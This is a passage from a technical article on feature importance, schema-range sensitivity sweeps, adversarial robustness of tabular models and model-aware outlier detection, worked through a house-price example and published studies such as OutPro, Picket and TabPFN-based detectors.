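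Borgonovo and colleagues also found a large distortion on real data. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, where prices are in thousands of dollars. When they restricted the shuffling, the importance of one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, fell from about 220 to 0.72. For comparison, the variance of the prices is 84. A random forest was much less affected because its predictions can't leave the range of the training prices.

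Shapley values have the same problem when they mix values from different records. For one Boston house with a predicted price of $6,000, the property-tax rate got a Shapley value of $448,000. The calculation included a prediction of −$1 million. Calculating v(S) only from plausible combinations avoids such predictions but again changes what the Shapley values mean. Record B's seven rooms would then get about +90,000 instead of +15,000, because homes with seven rooms average 172 m².

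Software increasingly lets analysts choose between these definitions. *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that includes a compromise, in which the user selects which features keep their relationship with the shuffled feature. *TRIP* (2025) offers a test of whether extrapolation has inflated the permutation scores, which an analyst can run before switching to a conditional method.

### What the schema allows

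None of these averages covers values far outside the training range. Suppose the house-price company adds a third feature, the number of days a home has been on the market, and each day lowers the predicted price by 100. In the training data, this feature has a mean of 30 days, a standard deviation of 20 and a maximum of 120. The constant in the formula rises to 53,000, so the predicted price of the average home is still 270,000. The schema's author chose a round number for the upper limit, 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

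An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows what happens as one feature of one record changes. For record i and feature j it is

ICEᵢⱼ(x) = f(xᵢ with its jth value replaced by x).

Averaging the curves of many records gives a partial dependence plot. With 1,000 records and 100 values per feature, the curves for three features need 300,000 predictions. Analysts usually draw them over the training range, and Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each curve that is plausible given the record's other features. To find possible damage, the curve has to continue to the schema's limits. In the linear model every curve is a straight line, so its total rise or fall is the coefficient times the width of the range:

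| Feature | Effect of one standard deviation | Sobol index, features treated as independent | Swing over the training range | Swing over the schema's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 60,000 | 0.992 | 360,000 | 19,980,000 |
| Rooms | 5,000 | 0.007 | 35,000 | 245,000 |
| Days on the market | 2,000 | 0.001 | 12,000 | 10,000,000 |

Within the range the schema allows, days on the market can move the predicted price about 41 times as far as rooms can. Yet it is the least important feature on average, so an analyst might reasonably leave it out of a report on the model. An extreme value could easily occur. For example, if a missing listing date were stored as 1 January 1970, which many computer systems use as day zero, the home would appear to have been on the market for more than 20,000 days. Its predicted price would fall by over 2 million and become negative.

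Sobol indices can show this too if the analyst changes the distribution of the inputs. If every value the schema allows is equally likely, the index for days on the market rises from 0.001 to 0.20, and the index for area falls to 0.80. The choice of input distribution matters more here than the choice between methods.

For models with many features or slow predictions, Morris screening is a cheaper first step:

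1. Pick a random starting point within the permitted ranges.
2. Change one feature by a fixed fraction of its range and record the change in the prediction, divided by that fraction.
3. From the new point, change the next feature, and continue until every feature has changed once.
4. Repeat from other starting points. For each feature, calculate the mean absolute effect and the standard deviation of the effects.

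With 50 features and 20 starting points, Morris's method takes 20 × 51 = 1,020 predictions. A high mean marks an influential feature. A high standard deviation means the effect depends on the starting point, either because the feature's own effect is curved or because it interacts with other features. The method doesn't distinguish between these causes, and its large steps can miss a narrow peak. Zhu and Apley consider Morris's and other derivative-based measures problematic for ranking features in trained models, but they aim to describe how a model behaves on its training data rather than at the schema's limits.

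A related method averages squared gradients over the whole input distribution. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), this average gives an upper bound on the total Sobol index under suitable conditions, including smoothness. A low average can therefore show that a feature has little influence on a smooth neural network, but it can't show this for a decision tree.

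### Sweeping each feature across its permitted range

The following procedure extends ICE curves to the schema's limits. It is a derivation from the formulas above, not a published method.

1. Choose a few hundred real records, including unusual ones such as mansions.
2. For each record and feature, replace the value with a series of values from the schema's minimum to its maximum. For a category, use every allowed value.
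3. Record the feature's swing, which is the highest prediction minus the lowest, and keep the largest swing found for any record.
4. Compare it with the swing over the training range and with the largest error the company could accept.
5. Where the swing is too large, tighten the schema if the extreme values are impossible, or add an alert if they are merely rare.

With 200 records, 50 features and 100 values per feature, the sweep takes a million predictions, which is less than two minutes at 10,000 predictions a second. A hundred evenly spaced areas between 10 and 10,000 m² are about 100 m² apart, so only two of them fall within the training range. Spacing the values evenly on a logarithmic scale works better, as long as they also include the smallest and largest training values.

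For days on the market, the company could lower the limit from 100,000 to 3,650 (ten years). The swing would fall from 10 million to 365,000, and the schema would reject a listing date of 1970. For area, a limit of 1,000 m² would reject record A but also a converted warehouse that really has 1,076 m², so an alert is the better choice.

The sweep can also determine where each alert should start. Suppose the company wants an alert whenever a value outside the training range moves the price by more than 50,000 from the price at the edge of that range. In the linear model, the distance from the edge is 50,000 divided by the size of the coefficient:

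| Feature | Training range | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 40 to 220 m² | Below 15 or above 245 m² |
| Rooms | 1 to 8 | Above 18 |
| Days on the market | 0 to 120 | Above 620 |

The mansion's area triggers an alert but its 12 rooms don't, because the four rooms beyond the training range add only 20,000 to the predicted price. Limits based on standard deviations would treat the two features alike, and days on the market would trigger many alerts over differences of a few thousand in the predicted price.

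A small swing doesn't guarantee a good prediction. The decision tree's swing for area is modest because its predictions level off, which is also why it probably underprices the mansion. The sweep measures how far a wrong value can move the prediction. It doesn't show when the model ignores a correct value, or estimate how often each error occurs.

### Interactions that single changes miss

Suppose the price formula has one more term,

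40 × (area − 100) × (rooms − 4).

For the average home, with 100 m² and four rooms, both brackets are zero. Changing only the area or only the number of rooms leaves the other bracket at zero, so changing one feature at a time from the average home can't reveal the term. If both features are at the schema's maximum, the term adds 40 × 9,900 × 46, or about 18.2 million.

The total Sobol index includes interactions, but this one would barely affect it when the index is computed over the training data. If area and rooms are independent, the interaction term has a standard deviation of 1,200 and contributes about 0.04% of the variance. An interaction that is negligible in ordinary records can still be very large in extreme ones.

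Starting the sweep from different records helps because a feature's effect can depend on the values of other features. For a home of 220 m², each additional room adds 9,800 instead of 5,000, so the swing for rooms is 480,200 instead of 245,000. To find the largest effects, the sweep would have to set two features to extreme values together. With 50 features, testing the four combinations of minimum and maximum for each pair on 200 records takes 980,000 predictions. These tests would still miss effects that peak in the middle of a range or involve three features.

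To check all the features of a live record at once, the software can run the model twice, first on the original record and then with every value clipped to the training range, and raise an alert if the predicted prices differ by more than 50,000. With the original two-feature formula, the prices differ by 1,712,000 for record A and by 380,000 for the mansion, so both trigger an alert. Record B doesn't, because clipping leaves it unchanged. The decision tree would never trigger an alert for a large area, since clipping 1,076 m² to 220 m² leaves the home in the same leaf.

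### Influential features under the submitter's control

The wrong values so far have been accidents, but a loan applicant or a fraudster may choose values on purpose. They can test the influence of only the features they supply. A seller who enters 110 m² for a 100 m² flat raises its predicted price by 20,000. Taking a home off the market and listing it again could reset its days on the market from 90 to zero and add 9,000 to the prediction. Both records look ordinary, so neither a range check nor an outlier detector would flag them.

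Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, measured how well neural networks withstand deliberately altered inputs that still obey the rules of the data. One of their five datasets comes from the lender Lending Club. The altered applications had to satisfy rules linking several fields, stay within the range of the training data and leave unchanged 19 features the lender controls. The figures below give the percentage of bad loans each network still recognised. Adversarial training means the network also learned from deliberately altered records.

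| Network | Ordinary inputs | Chosen inputs | Ordinary inputs, after adversarial training | Chosen inputs, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The five networks perform almost equally well on ordinary inputs, so a standard test would not show that STG is the only one that held up without special training. Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robustness in all cases, but on this dataset it ruined the performance of STG and TabNet even on ordinary inputs. The results also vary by field. All the malware detectors were robust from the start, while a TabNet model of survival in intensive care fell from 79.8% to 5.3%.

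Tabular foundation models did no better in a follow-up by some of the same researchers. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports 8.5% for TabPFN v2 and 10.2% for a similar model, TabICL, on the Lending Club data, compared with 52.6% for STG.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on the rules of the test. When they altered Lending Club records freely and then discarded the invalid ones, only 3.7 valid records on average changed a neural network's decision. When they kept the records valid throughout and altered only fields that a borrower could influence, the figure was 2,832, roughly a tenth of the test set. A company that only filters out invalid test records could therefore badly overestimate its model's safety.

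Zeng and colleagues also compared tests with and without limiting changes to fields the submitter controls. On the Lending Club data, about 2,830 decisions changed either way (the figure without the limit is derived from their success rate). On a dataset of online payments, the limit reduced the number of valid records that changed a decision from 93.7 to 4.3. They conclude that the danger depends on how much the features a model relies on overlap with those an outsider can change.

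Clipping numeric values to within three standard deviations of the mean didn't reliably help. On the Lending Club data, the area under the network's precision-recall curve fell from 0.308 on unaltered records to 0.105 on altered ones, and clipping didn't change the lower score. On the other two datasets with rules about valid records, clipping made the score worse. Clipping was unlikely to help because the test allowed changes of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely push a value past the limit. Adversarial training raised the Lending Club score on altered records to 0.316.

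The changes made in these tests may still differ from those real applicants make. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) notes that its artificial changes don't fully reflect applicants' incentives or lenders' checks. For example, an applicant who has to upload payslips can't freely choose what income to report, however sensitive the model is to it.

For the house-price company, such checks are most worthwhile for influential features that the seller supplies. Area is the first to check, because a modest exaggeration moves the price by tens of thousands, and a floor plan or land registry can confirm the true figure. For days on the market, the company could count from the first listing in its own records, so relisting a home would no longer change the price.

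## Detectors that weight features by their effect on the prediction

Standard outlier detectors measure only how unusual a record is, so they treat an extreme value the same way whether the feature strongly affects the prediction or is irrelevant to it. Suppose the house table also records the year of the last repainting, with a mean of 2015 and a standard deviation of eight years, and the price model ignores it. If someone enters 1915 instead of 2015 for an average flat, the value is 12.5 standard deviations from the mean. Most detectors would flag the record, although the error does not change the predicted price.

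Irrelevant features can also hide a harmful departure. When 98 meaningless columns were added to the house table, the Mahalanobis check usually missed record B, the 60 m² flat with seven rooms, which it catches when it uses only area and rooms. A model-aware detector is meant to solve both problems by using a prediction model to decide which features to compare and how much weight to give each.

### Weighting the house records by price

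In the linear house-price model, one standard deviation of area changes the price by 60,000 and one standard deviation of rooms by 5,000. A simple model-aware score multiplies each standardised distance from the average home by these effects:

score = 60,000 × |standardised area| + 5,000 × |standardised rooms|.

This is a simplification, and the published detectors below are more elaborate.

| Record | Sum of standardised distances | Weighted score |
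|---|---|---|
| A (1,076 m², 4 rooms, a typing error) | 32.5 | 1,952,000 |
| B (60 m², 7 rooms) | 4.3 | 95,000 |
| C (400 m², 12 rooms, a real mansion) | 18.0 | 640,000 |
| Ordinary large home (190 m², 7 rooms) | 6.0 | 195,000 |
| Average flat with the wrong repainting year | 12.5 | 0 |

The weights remove the false alarm about the repainting year and leave record A with by far the highest score. But they also make record B look more ordinary. If the house data follow a normal distribution, the share of ordinary homes that score higher than B rises from about 2% without the weights to about 14% with them.

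That is reasonable if the room count is wrong, because three extra rooms add only 15,000 to the price. But if someone dropped a digit from 160 m², the predicted price is 200,000 too low. The room count is the only evidence in the record that the area may be wrong, and the weights discard most of that evidence because the room count has little effect on the price. Weighting the two remaining features therefore makes B harder to find, even though removing the 98 meaningless columns makes it easier.

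### How OutPro scores a record

*General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* introduces OutPro, a detector for tables where the outcome is either continuous, such as a price, or a survival time. OutPro first trains a random forest. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf is a rule, such as "area between 90 and 110 m² and exactly five rooms".

OutPro finds out which features matter using VarPro (variable priority), a method from Lu and Ishwaran's *Model-independent variable selection via the rule-based variable priority* (2024). For each of many rules, VarPro removes the rule's limits on one feature ("releasing" it) and measures how much the average outcome of the matching training records changes.

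In the house data, five-room homes between 90 and 110 m² have an average area of about 102 m² and an average price of 279,000. Releasing the limit on area includes all five-room homes, which raises the average area to 124 m² and the average price by 44,000, to 323,000. Releasing the limit on rooms instead includes all homes between 90 and 110 m², which lowers the average price by only 9,000, to 270,000. Every average comes from real training homes, so VarPro, unlike shuffling, doesn't need predictions for artificial combinations of features.

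OutPro then scores a new record x as follows:

1. Keep the set S of features that VarPro finds predictive, and give each a weight wₛ according to its priority. The weights add up to 1.
2. Find the rules that x satisfies. Release one selected feature at a time, and count how often each training record falls inside the widened regions.
3. Rank the training records by W = n × Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ), where n is a record's total count and pₛ is the share of that count that comes from releasing feature s.
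4. Take the K highest-ranked records as the reference set. By default, K is a tenth of the training records, up to 5,000.
5. Average the weighted distance between x and the reference records, using only the selected features.

With the Manhattan distance, one of six distance measures in the paper, the last step is

d(x) = (1/K) Σ_z Σₛ wₛ |xₛ − zₛ|,

where z runs over the reference records and all features are standardised. The ranking in step 3 favours training records that resemble x in several respects. A home that appears 30 times after releasing area and 30 times after releasing rooms gets W = 60 × 0.5 = 30. A home that appears 60 times, but only after releasing area, gets 0.

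The house model's effects would give weights of about 0.92 for area and 0.08 for rooms. With these weights, record A scores at least 26 whichever training homes form the reference set, because none is larger than 220 m². Like an isolation forest trained on clean data, OutPro's forest can't distinguish record A from a 221 m² home with four rooms. OutPro's last step separates the two because it uses the recorded areas.

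The "model" in "model-aware" is the forest that OutPro trains, which may not be the model that makes the predictions. If the house-price company uses a neural network, OutPro's weights reflect which features are related to prices in the training data, but the network's predictions may depend on other features.

### How well OutPro found altered records

The paper compared OutPro with 15 other detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, LOF, isolation forests, one-class SVMs, nearest neighbours and several based on neural networks. It measured their performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-scoring records are mostly outliers.

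The first test used artificial data with 20 features, five of which affected the outcome. It shifted the two most predictive features by between 0.05 and 2 standard deviations, and counted a record as an outlier only if a value left the range from 0 to 1. At the smallest shift, only about 3% of the shifted records met this condition. OutPro with a product-based distance had the best average rank at every shift size.

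The second test used 61 regression tables with 47 to 1,066 records and 10 to 124 features, and the third used five gene-expression datasets with 78 to 240 patients and 475 to 881 features. Both tests altered records in three ways:

| Alteration | Result on the 61 tables | Result on the gene data |
|---|---|---|
| Warp: push values towards the ends of their normal range | One-class SVM, isolation forest, LOF and others beat OutPro | Isolation forest, nearest neighbours and one-class SVM led |
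| Joint: create odd combinations of values within range | All six versions of OutPro led | All six versions of OutPro led |
| Support: move values beyond the training range | OutPro led | Nearest neighbours led, with four versions of OutPro in the top six |

The tests altered only the top 10% of features by predictive power, as ranked by a separate gradient-boosting model. This favours a detector that concentrates on such features. The results show that OutPro can find departures in important features among many others. No test record had an extreme value only in an irrelevant feature, so the tests don't measure how often OutPro avoids flagging harmless extremes. The tests also don't cover odd combinations like record B, where the strange value may be in a feature with a low weight.

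The paper also removed parts of OutPro to see which ones helped. The table gives the average rank of five versions on the 61 tables, where 1 is best:

| Version | Joint | Support | Warp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OutPro | 2.88 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| Selected features and weights, ordinary nearest neighbours | 1.47 | 2.82 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Weights and forest neighbours, all features | 2.91 | 2.94 | 3.89 | 3.25 |
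| Selected features and forest neighbours, no weights | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.80 | 3.53 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours, all features, no weights | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.78 | 4.19 |

(The paper reports an average of 2.33 for the second row, but the three ranks average 2.20.) Ordinary nearest neighbours came close to the full method when they used VarPro's features and weights, and beat it on odd combinations. A team could therefore get much of the benefit by adding weights to a detector it already runs.

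The paper's medical example is less convincing. It used data from 6,142 patients who had surgery for oesophageal cancer, and held out those with deep tumours and cancer in the lymph nodes who had at least a set number of nodes removed. As this minimum rose from 0 to 30, the held-out patients' outlier scores fell, which the paper takes as support for removing about 30 nodes when a surgeon suspects a deep tumour. But at a minimum of 0, the training data contained no patients with this kind of disease. Raising the minimum to 30 added all those who had fewer than 30 nodes removed, and this alone would probably have lowered the scores, even if removing more nodes had no benefit.

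### Monitoring attributions instead of inputs

Feature attributions offer another way to take the model into account. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares the attributions of a new batch with those of familiar records:

1. Calculate Shapley values for a set of held-out records from the original source and for the new batch.
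2. Label the first group 0 and the second group 1.
3. Train a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the label from the attributions alone.
4. Measure its AUROC on records that it hasn't seen. A value near 50% means that the model uses its features in the same way in both groups.

If the AUROC is higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which features have changed their role. An earlier paper on the method, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), gives three artificial examples in which the method differs from simpler checks.

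In one example, a feature that has no effect on the outcome shifts by one standard deviation. A test on the inputs raises an alarm, while the attributions and predictions stay the same. In another example, two features swap ranges and their effects cancel out, so the attributions change but the distribution of predictions doesn't. The same would happen in the house data if a batch's homes were 5 m² larger on average but had two fewer rooms, since the two changes move the average price by 10,000 in opposite directions.

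The remaining example changes only the correlation between two features, from 0 to 0.2, in a model that approximates their product. With 50,000 records in each group, separate tests on the two inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The attributions reveal the change because each attribution in a product depends on both features. In the linear house model, each attribution depends on only one feature, so a bug that shuffled the room counts among the homes in a batch wouldn't change the distribution of any feature's attributions. A logistic regression couldn't distinguish that batch from a normal one, even though the batch would contain many odd combinations like record B.

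Mougan Navarro also varied the strength of a correlation and measured how closely each method's signal tracked it. The signal's correlation with the true strength was 0.99 for the attribution test, 0.97 for a comparison of predictions and 0.18 for a classifier on the raw inputs. The raw-input classifier was probably a weak baseline. If it was a logistic regression like the one used on the attributions, it could hardly detect a change that leaves every feature's mean the same.

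On US income data, where a growing share of the new records came from an ethnic group missing from the training data, the attribution test did no better than a feature-by-feature test on the inputs. Their signals had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, respectively, with the group's share. In such cases, the attribution test adds information about which features are involved, but this information can be unstable. For a model of commuting times trained in California, Mougan and colleagues found the largest change in Puerto Rico, with citizenship as the main cause. For the same task, Mougan Navarro reports the largest change in Kansas, with place of birth, race and working hours among the features involved.

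The test also needs a group of records. If one of 500 new records is a mistyped flat like record A and the rest are ordinary, even a classifier that ranks that flat above every familiar record would have an expected AUROC of only 50.1%. A company could use the attribution test to monitor each day's data, but it would need OutPro or an ordinary detector to find record A.

### Picket and errors that change a prediction

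An earlier system, Picket, addressed the problem more directly by learning which errors change a classifier's prediction. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) call a record a victim if the classifier would label it correctly given the correct values but mislabels it given the corrupted ones.

The earlier classifier predicts that homes above 120 m² will sell for more than 310,000. If the 100 m² flat in record A sells for less than that, A is a victim, because the error changes the prediction from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes". Entering 110 m² for the same flat would be harmless, because the prediction would still be "no". If record B's true area is 160 m² and the home sells for more than 310,000, B is also a victim, although neither of its values is extreme.

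Picket first trains a neural network to predict each value in a record from the others. The prediction error for each feature, called the reconstruction loss, measures how poorly the value fits the rest of the record. To protect this network and the classifier from corrupted training data, Picket removes records whose loss early in training is unusually high or unusually low. Ordinary errors tend to cause a high loss, while records planted by an attacker can have a low loss because they are often similar to each other and the network learns them quickly.

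For live records, it then trains a separate detector for each class the classifier can predict:

1. Take training records that the classifier gets right.
2. Add artificial errors of several kinds and sizes, and run the classifier again.
3. Label the records whose prediction changes as victims. Keep the original records and the altered ones with unchanged predictions as harmless examples.
4. Train a logistic regression to recognise victims from each record's values and reconstruction losses.

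When a new record arrives, the classifier predicts a class and the detector for that class decides whether to flag it. Liu and colleagues compared this with a detector that simply adds up the reconstruction losses and so ignores the classifier. The measure was F1, which combines the share of victims caught with the share of alerts that are right. These are the ranges over three types of classifier:

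| Dataset | Picket | Losses only |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.74–0.83 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Household survey | 0.82–0.86 | 0.72–0.74 |

If half of the test records are victims, flagging every record gives an F1 of 0.667. Several methods in the paper scored exactly that, so the detector that didn't use the classifier may have been only slightly better than flagging everything. But unlike the simple sum, Picket's detectors were also trained on labelled artificial errors, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from using the classifier.

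Picket did worse on the wine data when the errors were systematic, meaning that a fixed amount was added to the corrupted values. It scored 0.60 to 0.70, while a method that adds an "outlier" class to the classifier scored 0.72 to 0.80. An engineer also has to guess in advance what errors will occur. Liu and colleagues report that using a mixture of artificial errors worked nearly as well as knowing the real type. The largest gap was about 0.05, under deliberate attacks on the wine data.

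### When the model ignores the wrong feature

A detector that depends on a model can inherit the model's mistakes. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 training homes is in a flood zone, too few for the price model to learn that flood risk lowers a home's price by 100,000. The company then expands to a town on a river. An ordinary detector gives each flood-zone home a standardised distance of about 32 on that feature. A model-aware detector gives the feature no weight, so it doesn't flag these homes, even though the model overprices each one by 100,000. OutPro would probably miss them too, because its forest is trained on the same data.

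Mougan Navarro's experiments illustrate the problem. When a new group of people appeared in the data, the attributions of more complex models changed, but those of decision trees with only one or two levels of splits barely did. He concludes that the shift did not affect the simple models. It didn't affect how they used their features, but a model can fail to respond to a change that should alter its predictions. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy without new outcomes.

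A feature's effect on the prediction may also be unreliable far from the training data. The number of days on the market hardly affects the predicted price within the training data, so a method might drop it as unimportant. The detector would then miss a listing date wrongly stored as 1970, which lowers the predicted price by about 2 million. A small weight would be much safer than none, because at about 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, even a weight of 0.03 gives the record a distance of 30.

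VarPro avoids one source of unreliable effects by using only real training records. Lu and Ishwaran also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the importance of an irrelevant feature shrinks towards zero as the data grow. But neither the use of real records nor this proof establishes how a feature will affect predictions outside the training range. The OutPro paper acknowledges that errors in selecting features can distort both the reference set and the final score.

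Attributions for trees can also miss how extreme a value is. The house-price tree's predictions level off, so areas of 181 and 1,076 m² get the same attribution. Picket is less prone to problems outside the training data because it tests the classifier on altered records. However, its artificial errors in numeric features had standard deviations at most four times the normal level, while record A's area is 32.5 standard deviations from the mean.

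A model-independent detector is therefore safer when the data come from a new place or a new kind of customer, because the model may not have learned which features matter in such data. It is also safer when the aim is to find faulty data, because a feature with little effect may be the only clue to an error in an important one, as in record B. If several models use the same table, a detector weighted for one model may miss errors that distort another model's predictions.

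Model-aware weights are more useful when the table has many irrelevant columns and the people checking alerts have little time. The house-price company could flag records with an ordinary detector and use the weighted score only to choose which to check first. Record A would go to the top of the list. The record with the wrong repainting year and the flood-zone homes would be at the bottom, but someone could still notice that many of the low-priority alerts came from the same town.

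## False alarms on new customers and patients in tabular foundation models

When an estate agency joins a house-price service, its first records may look unusual simply because the agency is new. It may round areas differently or sell mostly homes with small rooms. A detector that measures distance from known records can flag many of these homes even if the model prices them well. These false alarms are a particular problem for tabular foundation models, because their only information about a customer's data comes from the table supplied when they make a prediction.

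### How a table serves as context

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe how they trained its second version:

1. Generate about 100 million artificial tables, each from a random network of causes and effects, so that some columns depend on others.
2. Hide the outcome in some rows of each table.
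3. Train a neural network to predict the hidden outcomes from the rest of the table.

The network's weights can then stay fixed. To price a home, the company gives TabPFN the new home and a table of past sales with their prices, called the context. The network returns a probability distribution over prices in a single pass. Each prediction depends on the context but not on the other new rows, so record A, the mistyped flat, can't affect the predicted prices of other homes in its batch.

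An error in the context can affect every prediction, because TabPFN standardises each feature with the context's mean and standard deviation. If 10 of 1,000 homes in the context had the same error as record A, the standard deviation of area would rise from 30 to about 102 m². A 30 m² difference between two ordinary homes would then be 0.3 standard deviations instead of 1.

Performance sometimes drops only slightly when the population changes. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on three datasets in which the new records came from a different population. They report AUROC losses of 0.3 to 6 points. Losses were smallest when the models predicted voter turnout in the southern United States using a context from the other regions. A detector that flagged every southern voter would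 therefore mostly flag people whose turnout the models could predict almost as well as that of other voters.

### Why unfamiliar rows get low confidence

A classifier's confidence might seem a better guide than distance, but in a tabular foundation model it also depends on how familiar a row is. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, a preprint, explain this with a simplified model. The probability of class y is

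p(y) = (απᵧ + wᵧ) / (α + w).

Here wᵧ is the new row's total similarity to context rows of class y, and w is its total similarity to all context rows. The prior probability of class y, before the model sees any data, is πᵧ, and α sets how much the prior counts. Similarity falls to zero with distance, so the model's confidence for a very distant row returns to the prior.

Suppose a model sorts homes into flats, terraced houses and detached houses, with a prior of 1/3 each and α = 1. These invented rows resemble only flats in the context:

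| New row | Total similarity to flats | Confidence in "flat" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from a familiar agency | 20 | 0.97 |
| Flat from a new agency | 1 | 0.67 |
| Houseboat, a type missing from the context | 3 | 0.83 |

The model's prediction is correct for the new agency's flat and wrong for the houseboat, yet its confidence is higher for the houseboat. A distance score has a similar problem, since a flat from a new agency can be as far from the context as a houseboat.

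This simplified model predicts the opposite of the ReLU theorem, under which a classifier usually becomes more confident far from its training data. Real foundation models don't always match this prediction. Wu and colleagues found that, on three tables, rows far from the context received higher confidence than closer ones. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that TabPFN will be uncertain about record A.

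### Detectors pretrained on artificial tables

The same kind of pretraining can produce an outlier detector. In *FoMo-0D*, Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024) trained a network on 1.6 million artificial tables with up to 100 features and five clusters. They drew ordinary rows from the central 90% of each table's distribution. To create outliers, they multiplied the variance of some features by five and kept rows outside that central region. The detector takes a table of ordinary records and a new record, and returns the probability that the new record is an outlier. It needs no training on the new table and has no settings to tune.

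On the 57 ADBench datasets, FoMo-0D had an average rank of 11.9, compared with 9.0 for ordinary nearest neighbours. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. On the largest dataset, FoMo-0D took 7.7 milliseconds per record, while nearest neighbours took 1.4 seconds to set up and 0.17 milliseconds per record, so nearest neighbours take less time in total from about 190 records on.

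Record A lies far beyond FoMo-0D's artificial outliers, whose standard deviation is only about 2.2 times that of ordinary points. In the main comparison, Shen and colleagues also applied a quantile transformation, which replaces values with their ranks. Quantile transformations usually give every value above the training maximum the same rank, so 221 and 1,076 m² would be indistinguishable.

TabPFN can also act as a detector without special pretraining. It predicts the first feature, then the second given the first, and so on, then multiplies the probabilities. Records with a low joint probability get a high anomaly score. For the house data, this resembles splitting the Mahalanobis distance into one part for area and another for rooms given area. TabPFN would therefore give the real mansion a higher score than record B, the 60 m² flat with seven rooms. *TASKBRIDGE* (Choi, Lee and Yoo, 2026)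 also objects that rare but valid records can receive high scores.

Their own method, TaskBridge, uses a general foundation model, TabICLv2, in a different way:

1. Take a table of ordinary records and invent prediction tasks from it, such as predicting the number of rooms from the area. Other tasks use combinations of features, typical groups of records, or how extreme a record is.
2. Test each task on ordinary records left out of the context and on deliberately disrupted copies of them. The model should give the correct answer a high probability for the ordinary records and a low one for the copies.
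3. Keep the tasks that separate the two best.
4. For a new record, calculate the answer to each task and look up the probability that the model gives it. Low probabilities produce a high outlier score.

The model would give record B's seven rooms almost no probability, because seven rooms are so unusual for 60 m². The mansion's 12 rooms fit its area, but they would also get a low probability if the model's predictions stay near eight rooms, the maximum in the context.

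Choi and colleagues compared TaskBridge with 30 other methods on the 790 tables that Ding and colleagues collected from the web. TaskBridge had the best average rank by AUROC, 8.4, but nearest neighbours came third with 9.8. OutFormer, a successor to FoMo-0D, had 13.3. TaskBridge was among the best three methods on 45% of the tables and nearest neighbours on 17%, so its advantage is larger than it appears from the average ranks. TaskBridge assumes that the records in its context are ordinary, and it performs worse when many of them are anomalies.

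### Known gestures from new people

None of these comparisons separates new customers from familiar ones. Wu and colleagues study data in which each row belongs to a group, such as one seller, user or patient, and to a class, such as a product category. A detector should accept a new seller's listing in a known category and reject a listing in a category missing from the context. The intensive-care benchmark counted patients from an unfamiliar age group as outliers, so a detector that flags unfamiliar groups could score well on that benchmark but badly on Wu and colleagues' test.

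Most evaluations split rows at random, so some of a seller's listings end up in the context and others in the test set. On six tables, Wu and colleagues replaced the ordinary test rows with rows of known classes from new groups and left the unknown-class rows unchanged. AUROC fell for all eight detectors, including by 5.2 points for the isolation forest and 15.8 points for the Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's hidden layers.

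One of the datasets contains gestures by different people. TabPFN's median confidence was:

| Rows | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Familiar people, known gestures | 0.98 |
| New people, known gestures | 0.51 |
| Unknown gesture | 0.76 |

A threshold of 0.6 would flag more than half of the new people's known gestures and miss more than half of the unknown ones. On this and three other tables, confidence had an AUROC below 24%, so it usually ranked rows in the wrong order. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 84% to 87% on three of the four tables, but it also gave new groups higher scores than familiar ones.

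The effect also occurred in other models, but it was stronger in foundation models. With new groups, the AUROC of the confidence score fell by 8.5 to 9.2 points for three foundation models, 5.1 points for CatBoost (a tree-based model) and 2.1 points for TabM (a neural network).

### Using held-out groups as a reference

A company has no records from future customers, but it can treat some existing customers as new. CCD (Context-Calibrated Detection), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, does this by changing the context, so it doesn't need to retrain the model:

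1. Divide the groups in the context into up to five parts. Remove one part and score its rows using the rest as context. Repeat until every row has a score from a context that doesn't contain its group.
2. Use these scores as the reference for newcomers. Convert a new row's score s into a position among the n reference scores and then into a normal score:

   u = Φ⁻¹[(number of reference scores ≤ s + ½) / (n + 1)],

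   where Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that position in a normal distribution.
3. Do this for three distances: the average distance to the ten nearest rows, the same distance using only the directions that separate the known classes, and the Mahalanobis distance in the model's hidden layers.
4. Combine the three normal scores into one distance score v. Each weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − ½|, where S is the probability that a row scores higher when its whole group is missing than a row does when a random part of the context is missing.
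5. Convert the model's confidence into a normal score c in the same way, so that low confidence gives a high score. Its weight a is the share of rows for which the model remains more than 90% confident when their group is missing.
6. Calculate the final score, (v + ac) / (1 + a).

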